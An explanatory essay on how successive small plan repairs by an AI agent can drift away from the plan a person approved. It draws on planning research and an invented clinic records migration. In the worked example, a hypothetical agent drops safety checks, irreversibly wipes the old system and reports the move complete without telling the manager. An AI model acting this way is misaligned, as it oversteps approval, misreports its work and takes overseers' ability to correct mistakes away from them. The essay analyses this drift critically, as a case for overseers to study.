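# How many small plan repairs can carry an AI agent away from the plan people approved

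## Plans, repairs and what approval covers

Plan repair means changing the part of a plan that no longer works and keeping the rest. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that studies how to choose sequences of actions, have worked on it since the 1970s. It has become a practical matter with AI agents, which are programs, now usually built around a language model, that carry out long tasks by operating other software. In several agent products, the agent writes a plan, a person approves it, and the agent carries it out with nobody watching each step. When a step fails, the agent changes the plan and goes on. Each change may be small and easy to defend, but enough of them could leave the agent following a plan that the person never saw and might have refused.

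### What a plan is

*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual definitions. A state is a set of facts that hold at one moment. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can run, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A goal describes the desired final state. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it succeeds when each action's preconditions hold as its turn comes and the goal holds after the last action.

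Suppose that an agent is to move a small clinic's patient records to a new computer system over a weekend. (The clinic is invented.) The manager approves ten actions:

1. Freeze bookings.
2. Make a full off-site backup.
3. Export the records.
4. Convert them to the new format.
5. Load them into a test copy of the new system.
6. Have a nurse check 200 records.
7. Load the new system.
8. Compare every record automatically.
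9. Keep the old system read-only for 30 days.
10. Reopen bookings.

The goal is that on Monday morning the staff work from the new system and every patient's record is complete and correct.

The order of the listed steps matters less than the dependencies between them. The agent cannot convert records before it has exported them, because the conversion needs the exported file. Planning researchers call this a causal link, which *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024) defines as an action that produces a fact, the fact itself, and a later action that needs it. Polyak and Tate (1998), in *Rationale in planning*, trace the idea to planning programs of the 1970s. One of these could record that scaffolding had to be up at step 6 and that step 4 had put it up. Some facts also have to stay true for a while. Freezing bookings keeps the old records from changing during the move, so the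 freeze has to stay in place from the export to the load.

The dependencies between actions determine how far a single failure reaches. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) counts the broken action and everything downstream of it, since each of those actions may have lost something it relied on. For one action broken at random in a plan of n actions, the average count is 1 + R/n, where R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through a chain. If ten actions are unrelated, the average is 1. The clinic's plan is close to a single chain, and in a chain of ten actions the average is 5.5, more than half the plan.

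That count is a worst case, because if the agent finds a substitute with the same effect as the broken action, every later step can stay unchanged. Much depends on what counts as "the same effect".

### Why plans break, and what an agent can do about it

A plan can run into trouble in two ways, according to Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) in *Plan stability*: the agent observes a state that differs from the expected one, or the goals change. Unexpected states often arise because outside events or other agents undo one of the plan's preconditions. One failure can also cause another elsewhere in the plan. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on travel itineraries that a traveller had already accepted. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, they give the example of a replacement flight that lands too late for a museum visit that nobody had changed.

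On Saturday morning, the clinic's agent has already frozen bookings and moves on to the backup, but the connection to the off-site store is down. Tewari distinguishes three responses.

The agent can *repair* the plan by replacing "make a full off-site backup" with "make a full backup on a spare disk at the clinic" and leaving the other nine actions unchanged.

The agent can *replan*, which means making a new plan from the present situation without trying to keep the old one. With bookings frozen and the old system still working, a new plan might move the records in batches over two weeks while both systems run side by side. That plan could well be better than the repaired one, but it would share few actions with the list the manager approved.

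Or the agent can *abandon* the goal, at least in its present form. It reopens bookings, leaves the records where they are and tells the manager. Tewari counts handing the matter to a human as abandoning the goal, along with breaking the goal up differently and giving up altogether.

Researchers do not use "repair" and "replanning" uniformly. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, call it replanning whether the agent starts afresh, stays close to the old plan or tries to honour the commitments that others have built on it. "Repair" also has several meanings, since Zaidins and colleagues prove that three repair algorithms fit three different definitions of the problem. The narrower usage is more helpful here because repair and replanning put a person's approval at risk in different ways. An overseer who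 sees a fresh plan knows that there is something to decide, but this is harder to recognise with a repaired plan because it looks like the old one.

That resemblance is also the main argument in favour of repair. Fox and colleagues, who found that repair preserved more of the old plan than replanning did, argue that such stability is valuable in itself. Tewari's model of the agent's choice penalizes the agent for every action that a revision changes, because overseers may have approved the old plan and other agents may depend on it. When a fresh plan takes no effort to produce, this penalty is the only reason in the model to keep the old one, and without it the best policy is to replan at every disturbance. Tewari derived this result from theory, without running any agents. But language models have made fresh plans easy to produce, and an agent whose designers put no value on continuity has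 little reason to keep to anything that a person approved.

Sometimes no repair exists. Yuan and colleagues therefore separate three outcomes: a revised itinerary that meets every requirement, a correct finding that no such itinerary is possible, and failure. In 125 of their 500 single-disruption cases, the trip could no longer be done as requested. An agent's failure to find a repair does not prove that none exists. The agent also may not make the problem solvable by quietly relaxing the traveller's requirements.

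The last rule is meant to keep a change of plan from becoming a change of goal. Some systems are designed to change their goals. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) deals with goal reasoning, in which an agent reviews its goals and may change them. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) describes a version in which a system whose plan has failed may try another way to reach the same goal, or defer the goal until conditions improve. Waiting for the next weekend would defer the goal. Deciding that it is enough for most of the clinic's records to arrive intact would change the goal, and that would be harder to notice because all ten actions could stay on the list unchanged.

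### What the person approved

The manager's approval most obviously covers the ten actions. Approval screens present plans at about this level of detail. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents pause for human decisions, describes plan-level approval as one decision on an abstract plan instead of a prompt at every step. The coding agent Devin has a checkpoint for the plan and a later one for the finished code.

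The laboratory agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) needs an operator's approval before it may use the instrument. A panel shows the operator which sample wells the agent may touch, the objective, the budget of injections and the method, and the operator clicks Approve or Deny. After approval the agent runs with no further sign-off, and the software checks each submission against the approved terms. The operator has approved a set of bounds more than a list of steps, and the agent may choose freely inside them. The agent also words the objective itself, based on the operator's message, so the operator approves a paraphrase of the original request.

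The goal is the second thing that approval covers, and an agent can easily read too much into it. The manager wants the records moved but may not accept every way of moving them. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, warns that approving a plan "is not blanket permission for any method". It also points out that the approval option a user picks determines how closely they will supervise the work that follows. With one option the user reviews every edit, while others allow long unattended runs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) similarly proposes that an agent that needs more access than it has been granted should ask for the addition separately. Under that rule, the clinic's agent might have to ask before copying patient records to a disk the plan didn't mention.

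The list also omits the reasons for the actions. The manager presumably wanted the backup off-site so that a fire, a burglary or an attack on the clinic's network could not destroy both the records and the backup. If the agent's model of the task defines the effect of action 2 as "a full backup exists", the spare disk counts as a substitute and every later action can still go ahead. If the effect is instead "a full backup exists outside the building", the same repair fails.

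Action 6 is even more vulnerable to removal. The new system can be loaded without a nurse first looking at 200 records. Unless somebody made that check a precondition of the load, a program that reads only causal links will find that no other action uses its effect. The manager may have included the check because a nurse would notice an allergy warning that had landed in a field nobody reads, which an automatic comparison of values could easily miss.

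Planning researchers have long known about this gap. Polyak and Tate divide the rationale of a plan into causality, dependencies and decisions, and found that decisions, meaning why the planner chose one option over the others, had received the least attention. They cite a study in which two people made plans together over a microphone. The two never passed on the plan simply as a set of actions, but talked about goals, relevant facts and problems with each other's proposals.

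Software can record some of the reasons behind a plan. Gerhard Wickler, Stephen Potter and Austin Tate, in a paper for ICAPS's *Workshop on Plan Analysis and Management* (2006), consider a bare list of activities adequate only for toy problems, and record with each activity what the planner added it to achieve. They concede that a program that searches through many options and backs out of the bad ones cannot in general explain its choices usefully. Recorded reasons can also contain very little information. In *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation*, the reason stored with the constraints that come with a new step is that the program added the step. This lets the program undo its decision later, but would not help anyone who wanted to know whether the nurse could be spared.

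It is hard to say how often agents leave an agreed plan in practice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, classes 763 reports (11.5 per cent) as "execution deviation", which covers any departure from the expected course, including departures from a plan the agent had agreed with the user or announced. The figure therefore does not isolate repairs, and people who write about their agents online are not a random sample. The reports do show that users notice such departures and mind them.

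### Measuring the difference

The *approved baseline*, P0, is the plan as the manager first approved it, kept in a copy that nobody edits. The *current plan*, Pt, is the plan the agent is following after t repairs. Finished actions stay in Pt, so carrying out a step does not count as a change.

*Plan distance* measures how much two plans differ. Unless stated otherwise, it is the number of actions that appear in only one of the two plans, a measure that Talamadupula and colleagues credit to Fox and colleagues.

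d(P, Q) = |P \ Q| + |Q \ P|

Replacing the off-site backup with the spare disk removes one action and adds one, so d(P0, P1) = 2.

Two running figures follow from it. The *distance from the baseline* is d(P0, Pt), which compares the approved plan with the current one and ignores everything in between. *Accumulated change* is the sum over all repairs so far:

d(P0, P1) + d(P1, P2) + … + d(Pt−1, Pt)

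If the connection came back and the agent restored the off-site backup, the distance from the baseline would return to 0, but accumulated change would be 4. *Drift* is growth in the distance from the baseline over a chain of repairs when no one has approved the result. If the manager reads all of P1 and accepts it, P1 may become the new baseline, which restarts the count.

The measure is crude. It ignores order, so moving the nurse's check to after the new system is live doesn't increase the distance, even though the check would then come too late to stop a bad load. It also weighs all actions alike. Talamadupula and colleagues generated 48 warehouse problems in which packages fell off carriers and vehicles broke down. They had a planner revise its plans in three ways: from scratch, keeping as many of the old actions as possible, or keeping as many of the commitments between agents as possible.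 The revisions that kept the most actions generally broke the most commitments, even more than starting from scratch. The few actions that changed could be the ones that others relied on, and an action that was kept did not always serve its original purpose in the new circumstances. A small distance is therefore weak evidence that a plan still does what people approved it for. However, the distance is a simple count that software can keep through any number of repairs.

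The spare disk is a reasonable repair to the plan as it stood on Saturday morning. Every precondition holds, the goal is still in reach, and the distance is 2. At that point the current plan is identical to the approved baseline, P0, so one check covers both. From the second repair on, the two plans differ. In a weekend with six failures the agent would make six such checks, but only the first would involve P0. The other five would compare each repair with an already repaired plan, so passing them would not establish that the repairs were acceptable against P0.

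## How one repair is made and accepted

A repair program goes through four stages to swap the clinic's off-site backup for a spare disk. It detects that a fact has changed, finds the actions that relied on that fact, searches for a change to the plan and checks the result. The designers' choices at each stage determine which repairs the program can find and which it will accept.

### From a changed fact to an accepted plan

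*Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* (Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, 2020) describes a repair program, SHOPFixer, in enough detail to apply it to the clinic's Saturday morning. As SHOPFixer builds a plan, it records a causal link for every precondition and indexes the links by fact. When the connection to the off-site store goes down, it looks up the fact "the off-site store is reachable" and finds the earliest action that needs it, the backup. If no action needed the connection, the program would leave the plan unchanged.

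Because the lookup starts from the fact, SHOPFixer can catch a failure hours before the agent reaches the affected action. IPyHOPPER, one of the three programs that Zaidins and colleagues compared, simulates the rest of the plan to find where it would fail. A simpler agent would find the problem only when the backup command returned an error.

The lookup can also raise false alarms. Goldman and colleagues give the example of a task that requires an employee at a monitoring station. Several employees may be on duty, but the link records only one of them, and when that person leaves, SHOPFixer treats the task as broken even though a colleague is still at a desk. The designers accept this because an exact test could take far too long and the shortcut never misses a real failure. They describe the drawback as extra computation. When people have approved the plan, a false alarm may also lead the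 agent to change a step that had nothing wrong with it.

SHOPFixer next freezes the part of the plan that the agent has already carried out. A repair can add an action that reopens bookings, but it can't remove the earlier action that closed them. The search resumes at the point where the planner chose the broken action, with updated facts, and goes back to earlier choices only if nothing works there. It therefore finds the option of using a spare disk long before it finds a different way of moving the clinic's records.

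Finally, the program checks whether the repaired plan would still succeed from the present state. With the spare disk it would, so the program accepts the repair and the agent carries on. The check does not involve the manager or the plan the manager approved. It uses only the repaired plan, the present state and the goal, so a valid plan that shared no actions with the old one would also pass.

### Why designers want the change to be small

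Fox and colleagues proposed a criterion that favors the spare disk. They called the similarity of a new plan to the old one its *stability*, by analogy with control theory, and measured it by plan distance, with a smaller distance meaning a more stable repair. They then adapted LPG, a planner that makes local changes to an unfinished plan, so that this distance helped determine which version it developed further.

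In their tests, the world changed after planning had finished but before the agent had done anything. Goldman and colleagues extended LPG to handle disruptions partway through a plan, and ran it and SHOPFixer on more than 700 planning and repair problems about Mars rovers, satellites and a factory filling orders. With both programs, repair stayed closer to the old plan than replanning did. Repair saved time less consistently. On most of the rover problems, LPG took about 0.02 seconds whether it repaired the plan or replanned.

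The main argument for stability is that it helps the people who have to live with the plan. In *Online Plan Modification in Uncertain Resource-Constrained Environments*, Harris, Hawes and Dearden (2021), who design planning software for robot submarines, quote Fox and colleagues' argument that stability "allows confidence to be maintained in the safe operation" of an autonomous system. Goldman and colleagues add that radical changes after a trivial disruption confuse users. Small changes are also quicker to check. A manager who spent an hour checking the original ten actions would need another hour for ten new ones, but perhaps two minutes for one changed line.

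That last argument holds only if the manager reads the changed line. When an agent repairs its plan and continues without asking, nobody spends even the two minutes needed to check the change, and its small size becomes a reason to skip the check.

Stability also preserves the old plan's flaws. Harris and colleagues show this with a puzzle about hikers, cars and tents. A standard planner produced a plan whose first nine actions did little except swap two tents for no reason. When their software added a new goal to the plan, it kept the tent swap because it was built to preserve the existing structure.

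### Small by which measure?

Plan distance does not measure the order of actions. In *Plan proximity*, Patrón and Birch (2009) give the example of the plans "A, B" and "B, A", which have a distance of 0 because they contain the same actions. To account for order, they find the longest series of actions that both plans contain in the same order, then count the actions left over in both plans. Here that series has one action, which leaves one over in each plan, so the difference is 2. They divide this by the total number of actions in the two plans, 4, to get 0.5.

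They also compare where the plans are expected to end up. They list every fact that could be true or false, count those on which the two final states disagree, and divide by the length of the list. *Plan proximity* combines the two figures:

proximity = 1 − α × (plan difference) − (1 − α) × (state difference)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and defaults to 0.5. Suppose the clinic's agent moves the nurse's check to just after the new system is loaded. One action is then out of place in each ten-action plan, so the plan difference is 2/20, or 0.1. The expected final state is the same. With the default weight, the move lowers proximity only from 1 to 0.95, even though the check now comes too late.

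Goldman and colleagues object to counting actions for a different reason. Under such a count, replacing truck 1 with truck 2 on a road is as large a change as replacing it with a Venetian water bus. They prefer a measure based on file compression. If two plans are alike, a compression program can store both in little more space than one, and the extra space needed indicates how much they differ. This measure suits a haulage firm with interchangeable trucks, but it may suit the clinic badly, because "back up to the off-site store" and "back up to the spare disk" are nearly the same text, and the manager cared about the few words that differ.

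A designer could also count causal links instead of actions. If five later steps rely on the backup, replacing it breaks five links and creates five new ones, so replacing an action counts as a larger change when more steps depend on it. The table compares three changes to the clinic's plan, assuming that only the load into the new system depends on the backup and that the backup depends on no earlier step.

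| Change to the plan | Actions, ignoring order | Actions, in order | Causal links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare disk replaces off-site backup | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nurse's check dropped | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nurse's check moved to after the load | 0 | 2 | 0 |

By all of these measures, removing the nurse's check is a smaller change than using a different disk, because a replacement counts as two differences (one removal and one addition) and a deletion counts as one.

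Counting commitments gets closer to what people care about. At the clinic, the nurse has agreed to come in on Saturday afternoon, and the receptionists have told patients that they can book again on Monday. Somebody would have to write these commitments into the problem before a planner could take them into account. Talamadupula and colleagues had to do this for their warehouse, where the plans that kept the most actions also broke the most commitments. Weights also depend on someone supplying this information. A designer could make the nurse's check count for 50 ordinary actions, but would first have to learn from the manager that it matters that much.

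### The smallest valid repair

Most repair programs search near the old plan first and stop when they find a plan that works, which may not be the one with the smallest change. Yuan and colleagues define the ideal revision of an itinerary as the one with the fewest edits among those valid in the changed world, and note that none of the methods they tested is guaranteed to find it.

An ordinary planner can find the most stable valid repair if someone first adds penalties to the planning problem. An action from the old plan carries no penalty, up to the number of times the old plan used it. Any other action adds a penalty of 1. Once the new plan is complete, each old action it left out also adds 1. The total penalty equals the plan distance, so a planner that minimizes the total finds the most stable valid repair.

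Now suppose the nurse calls in ill. Finding another nurse counts as two changes, because the plan loses one action and gains one. Dropping the check counts as one. No later action needs the check, and the planner's version of the goal covers only the state of the records on Monday, not who looked at them on Saturday. Both repairs are valid, so the planner must choose the smaller one, which leaves out the nurse.

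The planner correctly found the smallest change that satisfies every written requirement. A more thorough search would only find that change more reliably. A program that accepts the first repair it finds might have called another nurse by luck.

### Repairing a plan made of tasks and subtasks

In *hierarchical task network* (HTN) planning, people supply a library of methods, each of which breaks a task into smaller tasks, and the planner applies methods until only actions are left. This produces a tree with the overall job at the top and the actions at the tips. In the clinic's tree, one task might be "secure the old records". The manager's approved plan does this by freezing bookings and then making an off-site backup. The library might also hold a second method for the same task, which moves reception to paper bookings and then copies the records to a spare disk.

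A tree lets a repair program start with the small task around the broken action. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER both redo that task first, and move up to larger tasks only if that fails. But in the version that Goldman and colleagues describe, SHOPFixer loses the old breakdown of the tasks that follow the repaired one under the same method, and has to plan them again. So a problem with the backup could lead to new choices about the test copy or the load, even though nothing had disturbed them. The designers list this as a fault to fix.

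SHOPFixer, IPyHOPPER and a third program, Rewrite, implement the three definitions of repair that Zaidins and colleagues worked out. In the clinic example, the connection fails after the agent has frozen bookings. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER can treat "secure the old records" as having failed and restart it with the second method. The agent will then have frozen bookings, moved reception to paper and copied the records to a disk. Rewrite would reject this repair because it requires all the agent's actions, including those already carried out, to form one proper breakdown of the original job, and no method in the library produces those three actions in a row. It enforces this rule by setting a new planning problem in which any solution must begin with the actions already carried out.

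SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER differ in how they treat the preconditions of methods. The library might allow the clinic to load the new system at a weekend only while the software supplier has someone on call. The load itself can run without the supplier, so this is a precondition of the method, not of the action. If the supplier's engineer goes off duty, SHOPFixer counts the remaining plan as broken. IPyHOPPER does not, because it checks only whether the remaining actions can run, and they still can. IPyHOPPER's definition therefore accepts every repair that SHOPFixer's does, as well as some that SHOPFixer's rejects. People who write a library may well put their rules about when a procedure is allowed in the method preconditions, which IPyHOPPER does not recheck.

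Rewrite's strictness prevents it from repairing some plans. In tests on satellite problems, it repaired between 60 and 85 per cent of plans, while SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER repaired all of them. In one failure, an instrument lost its calibration just before it was due to make an observation. The sensible course is to calibrate again, but the methods in that library always follow a calibration with an observation. No proper plan therefore contains two calibrations in a row, so Rewrite found no repair. Goldman and colleagues concede that Rewrite's definition is arguably more correct, but say it can equally be accused of imposing counterintuitive limits.

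Rewrite is attractive to someone who approved a plan because, unlike the other two, it ties each repair to the job as people first set it. However, it does not tie the repair to the plan. It keeps the actions already carried out, but nothing in it favors keeping the rest of the plan, all of which it may replace as long as the result fits the library. If the library contains a way of moving records without a nurse's check, Rewrite can switch to it.

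### How much of a plan one repair preserves

Yuan and colleagues compared IPyHOPPER with replanning on the travel itineraries from the last section. For replanning, a language model converted the traveller's request into structured requirements, and a constraint solver then searched for an itinerary that met them, with no instruction to keep it close to the accepted one. IPyHOPPER rebuilt a task tree from the accepted itinerary and repaired the tree without using a language model.

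On the 500 cases with a single disruption, replanning with the Gemini 3.8 Flash model gave 485 correct outcomes and IPyHOPPER gave 484, but IPyHOPPER changed less of the itinerary. In the 346 cases where both produced a valid itinerary, IPyHOPPER made 1.0 edits on average and replanning made 6.8. IPyHOPPER kept about 93 per cent of the traveller's arrangements and replanning kept about 65 per cent. These edits count whole arrangements, such as the hotel in one city, so exchanging one hotel for another is a single edit, whereas the plan distance would be 2.

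An average of 1.0 is the lowest possible, because at least one booking had disappeared in every case. Some of that success came from the set-up, because the researchers gave IPyHOPPER replacement candidates aimed at the disrupted bookings and gave the replanner no reason to preserve anything. They say the gap cannot be attributed to repair as such. The result still fairly shows what happens when nobody tells a replanner to keep as much of the original plan as possible. A traveller who loses one museum visit gets back a trip with a third of the arrangements changed.

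Another 200 cases had two or three disruptions at once. Replanning now did slightly better, solving 93 per cent of them, while IPyHOPPER solved 89 per cent and ran out of time in 12 cases. Where both succeeded, IPyHOPPER made 2.2 edits on average and kept about 87 per cent of the arrangements, while replanning made 9.1 edits and kept about 57 per cent.

In a third method, which is closer to how many current agents work, a language model edited the itinerary directly by adding, replacing or deleting items. When it succeeded, it made as few edits as IPyHOPPER, but it succeeded less often as the damage grew. With Gemini, it repaired 46 of 50 trips that had lost a flight and a hotel, and 19 of 50 that had lost a flight, a hotel and an attraction. The two groups contained different trips, so the extra loss may not explain the whole drop. On single disruptions, this method used about 20,000 tokens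 (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) per case, compared with roughly 1,000 for replanning.

### Repairing the same plan again and again

These experiments deal with one repair at a time. Zaidins and colleagues injected one disturbance into each run. Yuan and colleagues presented their double and triple disruptions together, so each itinerary was revised once, and they compared the revision with the itinerary the traveller had accepted. If the flight, the hotel and the museum had dropped out on three different days, the second and third revisions would have started from an itinerary the traveller had never accepted, unless the designers made the agent return each time to the one first approved.

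Robot submarines face this kind of sequence. Harris and colleagues consider vehicles that spend months at sea collecting survey data, with little chance for anyone to step in. Nobody can predict exactly how fast these vehicles will drain their batteries. Before the mission, the software prepares a plan fragment for each survey the vehicle might do. At set points along the way, it estimates the chance that battery and memory will last. If the chance falls below 84.1 per cent, it drops surveys until the estimate recovers. If there seems to be power to spare, it tries to add a fragment for another survey.

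People have approved the risks of the mission in advance, and Harris and colleagues argue that a vehicle that keeps modifying its existing plan will stay closer to the plan they approved than one that keeps starting afresh. They cite a study of why operators have been slow to adopt adaptive planning, in which unpredictable behaviour was the largest concern of expert operators, at 39.7 per cent. They also note that a user could, in theory, read all the fragments before launch. An agent built on a language model lacks this safeguard if it can write a new step whenever it needs one.

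Frequent small changes can also use the battery efficiently. In simulated missions, the software earned 93.2 per cent as much reward per unit of battery as a planner that searched far more thoroughly for the best set of surveys.

The rules for accepting a change don't refer to the agreed plan. The vehicle can add a survey only if the modified plan keeps the chance of success above the threshold and scores better than the current plan. It can drop a survey only if doing so lowers the risk, and it chooses the option that leaves the best-scoring plan. In the simulations, the vehicle set out with five or ten surveys from a list of 20, and could drop any of them and add any of the others. The rules would permit a mission to end with none of the agreed surveys left on its list, through changes that each reduced a risk or raised the expected reward. The vehicle would probably stay closer to the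 agreed plan than if it replanned every time, but nothing enforces this.

Dropping one item can also lead the software to drop others. When it removes a survey, it removes every action that served only that survey, then every action that served only those actions. This is logical and saves battery. Under the same rule, a clinic agent that dropped the nurse's check would also drop the step that loads data into the test copy, because that step was there only to give the nurse something to check.

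One experiment by Harris and colleagues hints at what can go wrong when a system keeps resetting its point of comparison. They tried a second rule for deciding when to reconsider the plan, which compared the power and memory used with the amounts expected and restarted the comparison after each modification. When resources were scarce, 98 per cent of missions succeeded under the main rule, and 5.5 percentage points fewer under the restarting rule. Across all missions, the restarting rule removed nearly as many surveys as it added, and the researchers suspect that it was putting back surveys it had removed earlier. The main rule also looked ahead to what the rest of the plan would need, so the restarts may not explain the whole difference.

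The formal definitions that Zaidins and colleagues give for SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER are just as open-ended. If a repaired plan would fail at a later action, any repair of that plan also counts as a repair of the plan before it. The definitions don't limit the number of rounds or the total amount of change. After enough rounds, a correct repair of the original plan can contain none of that plan's remaining actions.

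## How acceptable repairs add up to an unapproved plan

Suppose six things go wrong at the clinic over the weekend, one after another. Each time, the agent replaces one action, leaves the other nine unchanged, and checks that the revised plan can still reach the goal. The manager is at home and hears nothing until Monday.

### Six failures and six repairs

On Saturday morning the connection to the off-site store is down, so the agent makes the full backup on a local disk.

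The disk turns out too small for the clinic's whole archive, so the agent backs up only the last two years of records. Those cover most patients with upcoming appointments, and the old system, which the plan keeps for 30 days, still holds the older records.

Next, the test copy of the new system runs out of space, so the agent loads just a sample of the records into it. This seems harmless because the nurse was only going to look at 200 of them.

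Then the nurse calls in sick. The agent writes a script that opens the same 200 records and checks that each field contains the right kind of value.

Before the main load, the new system's installer reports that the clinic's server has room to load the new system beside the old one, but not to run both. The agent removes the 30 days of read-only access from the plan and adds a step to wipe the old system after loading. The plan includes a backup, and the automatic comparison of every record will run before the wipe.

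On Sunday evening, that comparison is on track to finish on Tuesday, but reception opens on Monday. The agent instead compares only the number of records in the two systems. The numbers match, so it wipes the old system, reopens bookings and reports that the move is complete.

| Repair | Approved action it removes | Distance from the baseline | Accumulated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up to a local disk | Full off-site backup | 2 | 2 |
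| Back up only the last two years | None (it replaces the full local backup) | 2 | 4 |
| Load only a sample into the test copy | Load all records into the test copy | 4 | 6 |
| Replace the nurse with a script | Nurse's check of 200 records | 6 | 8 |
| Wipe the old system after loading | Keep the old system for 30 days | 8 | 10 |
| Compare only record counts | Compare every record | 10 | 12 |

Each repair kept 90 per cent of the plan it started from, about the share that repair preserved in the travel experiments. Yet half of the approved actions are gone. The remaining five move the records (freeze, export, convert, load and reopen). The lost actions were meant to catch mistakes or make them reversible.

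Suppose the conversion put a penicillin allergy, recorded in 2017, into a field that nobody reads. Under the approved plan, the nurse might have noticed. If not, a doctor who became suspicious a week later could have looked the patient up in the old system. Under the repaired plan, the sample may not have included this patient, and the script would have passed any field with a plausible value. The record counts match because the record exists. The old system and the export file on the same server are gone, and the backup goes back only two years, so the clinic has no correct copy to fix the error from.

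### How far a chain of repairs can go

A limit on the size of each repair does restrict the whole chain, though only loosely. Plan distance follows the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, which mathematicians call the triangle inequality. For any three plans P, Q and R:

d(P, R) ≤ d(P, Q) + d(Q, R)

An action that is in P but not in R adds 1 to d(P, R). If Q lacks it too, it also adds 1 to d(P, Q). If Q contains it, it also adds 1 to d(Q, R). The same reasoning covers an action that is in R but not in P. Every action that counts toward d(P, R) therefore counts at least once toward d(P, Q) + d(Q, R).

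Applying the rule along a chain of k repairs, with a per-repair limit of e, gives:

d(P0, Pk) ≤ d(P0, P1) + d(P1, P2) + … + d(Pk−1, Pk) ≤ k × e

The middle expression is the accumulated change. With a limit of 2, six repairs can move the plan a distance of at most 12. Ten repairs can move it 20, which is the distance between two ten-action plans with nothing in common. So a per-repair limit controls how fast a plan can move away from the baseline, but enough repairs can still replace every action. The ordered count of actions and the count of causal links from the last section obey the same inequality, so using either would change the numbers but not the argument.

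The clinic's plan ended at a distance of 10, below the maximum of 12, because one repair added the full local backup and the next removed it. This added 2 to the accumulated change but nothing to the distance. A chain reaches the maximum when every repair uses its full allowance and no repair restores an action that was removed earlier or removes one that was added earlier. If the second failure had affected a different approved action, six of the ten approved actions would have been removed and the distance would have been 12.

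Repairs can also cancel out, as when the agent goes back to the off-site store. If an unreliable connection made it switch 20 times and finish where it started, neither running figure would describe the weekend very well. The accumulated change would be 40, which could lead a reader to think the plan was ruined. The distance would be 0, which would not reflect the disk full of patient records now in a drawer at the clinic.

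Between the best case and the worst there is a simple average. Suppose that each repair replaces one of the n actions in the current plan, chosen at random, and never restores an original. A given original action escapes one repair with probability 1 − 1/n, and escapes k repairs with probability (1 − 1/n)^k. The expected share of the approved plan that has been lost is therefore:

1 − (1 − 1/n)^k

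For a plan of ten actions:

| Repairs | Largest possible share replaced | Expected share replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 27% |
| 6 | 60% | 47% |
| 10 | 100% | 65% |
| 20 | 100% | 88% |

The expected share of the approved plan that is lost grows more slowly as repairs accumulate, because a later repair is more likely to change an action that the agent has already replaced. Longer plans also lose a smaller share to the same number of repairs. With 50 actions, the expected loss after 20 such repairs is 33 per cent.

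Tewari reports that Fox and colleagues found that as little as 15 to 20 per cent of a plan survives when a planner starts afresh. Under the formula, a ten-action plan falls to that level after 16 to 18 repairs. By then repair has preserved no more of the plan than replanning might have, but the overseer has never seen a plan that looked new.

Real failures do not hit steps at random. One step may fail repeatedly, so the agent keeps replacing its own replacement and the distance stays at 2. The agent cannot change actions it has already carried out, so late repairs can change only the remaining ones. The formula also treats all actions as equally easy to replace, but checks and safeguards that no later action relies on are easier to replace than the steps that carry out the task. The clinic's lopsided losses are not evidence of this, because the failures are invented.

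### Why "close enough" does not carry over

If the manager compared the last two versions of the plan, the only difference would be one line about how to compare the records, and that change might well seem acceptable. Each earlier change could seem acceptable too. But the manager would surely refuse the final plan if they compared it with the original.

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Taller than" is transitive, because if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carol, then Ann is taller than Carol. The relations "differs by no more than one replaced action" and "close enough to approve" are not transitive.

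Philosophers know the problem from the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but anyone who applies that rule often enough must conclude that five grains are a heap. Elson's *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* calls such rules tolerance principles. They are compelling, but philosophers widely agree that they are false. Somewhere in the series one grain does make the difference. Philosophers disagree about whether that point exists but is unknowable, or whether the meaning of "heap" leaves it unsettled.

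The claim that one small repair cannot turn an approved plan into an unapproved one is also a tolerance principle. An agent that compares each plan only with the one before it acts as if this principle were true.

Elson uses the example of a shepherd to show how much an exact line can matter. The shepherd wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path, by nightfall, which is ten hours away. If a cairn means exactly 15 stones and each takes half an hour to move, the shepherd can watch television for two and a half hours and then start. Without a definite number, one stone never seems to make the difference between a cairn and a mere pile, so the shepherd always has time for another episode and never begins. A definite number solves the problem even if nobody can show that 15 is better than 14.

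The self-torturer is a harder case, because every step brings a real benefit. Quinn (1990) introduced it to philosophy in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, and the details here come from the 1994 reprint. Someone wears a medical device that passes electric current through the body, with 1,001 settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week the wearer may turn the dial up by one setting and receive $10,000, but may never turn it back. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so each week there seems to be a good reason to take the money. Distant settings feel very different, and the high ones are so painful that the wearer would give up the whole fortune to return to 0.

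Each of the clinic's repairs similarly gets the agent past a real obstacle by giving up something that looks trivial, and some of these losses cannot be reversed.

Quinn concluded that the wearer's preferences are intransitive, and that the wearer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, agree that the wearer must stop somewhere but deny that it has to be at the planned setting. They see nothing irrational in stopping at 26 instead of a planned 25, with more money and no noticeable difference in pain.

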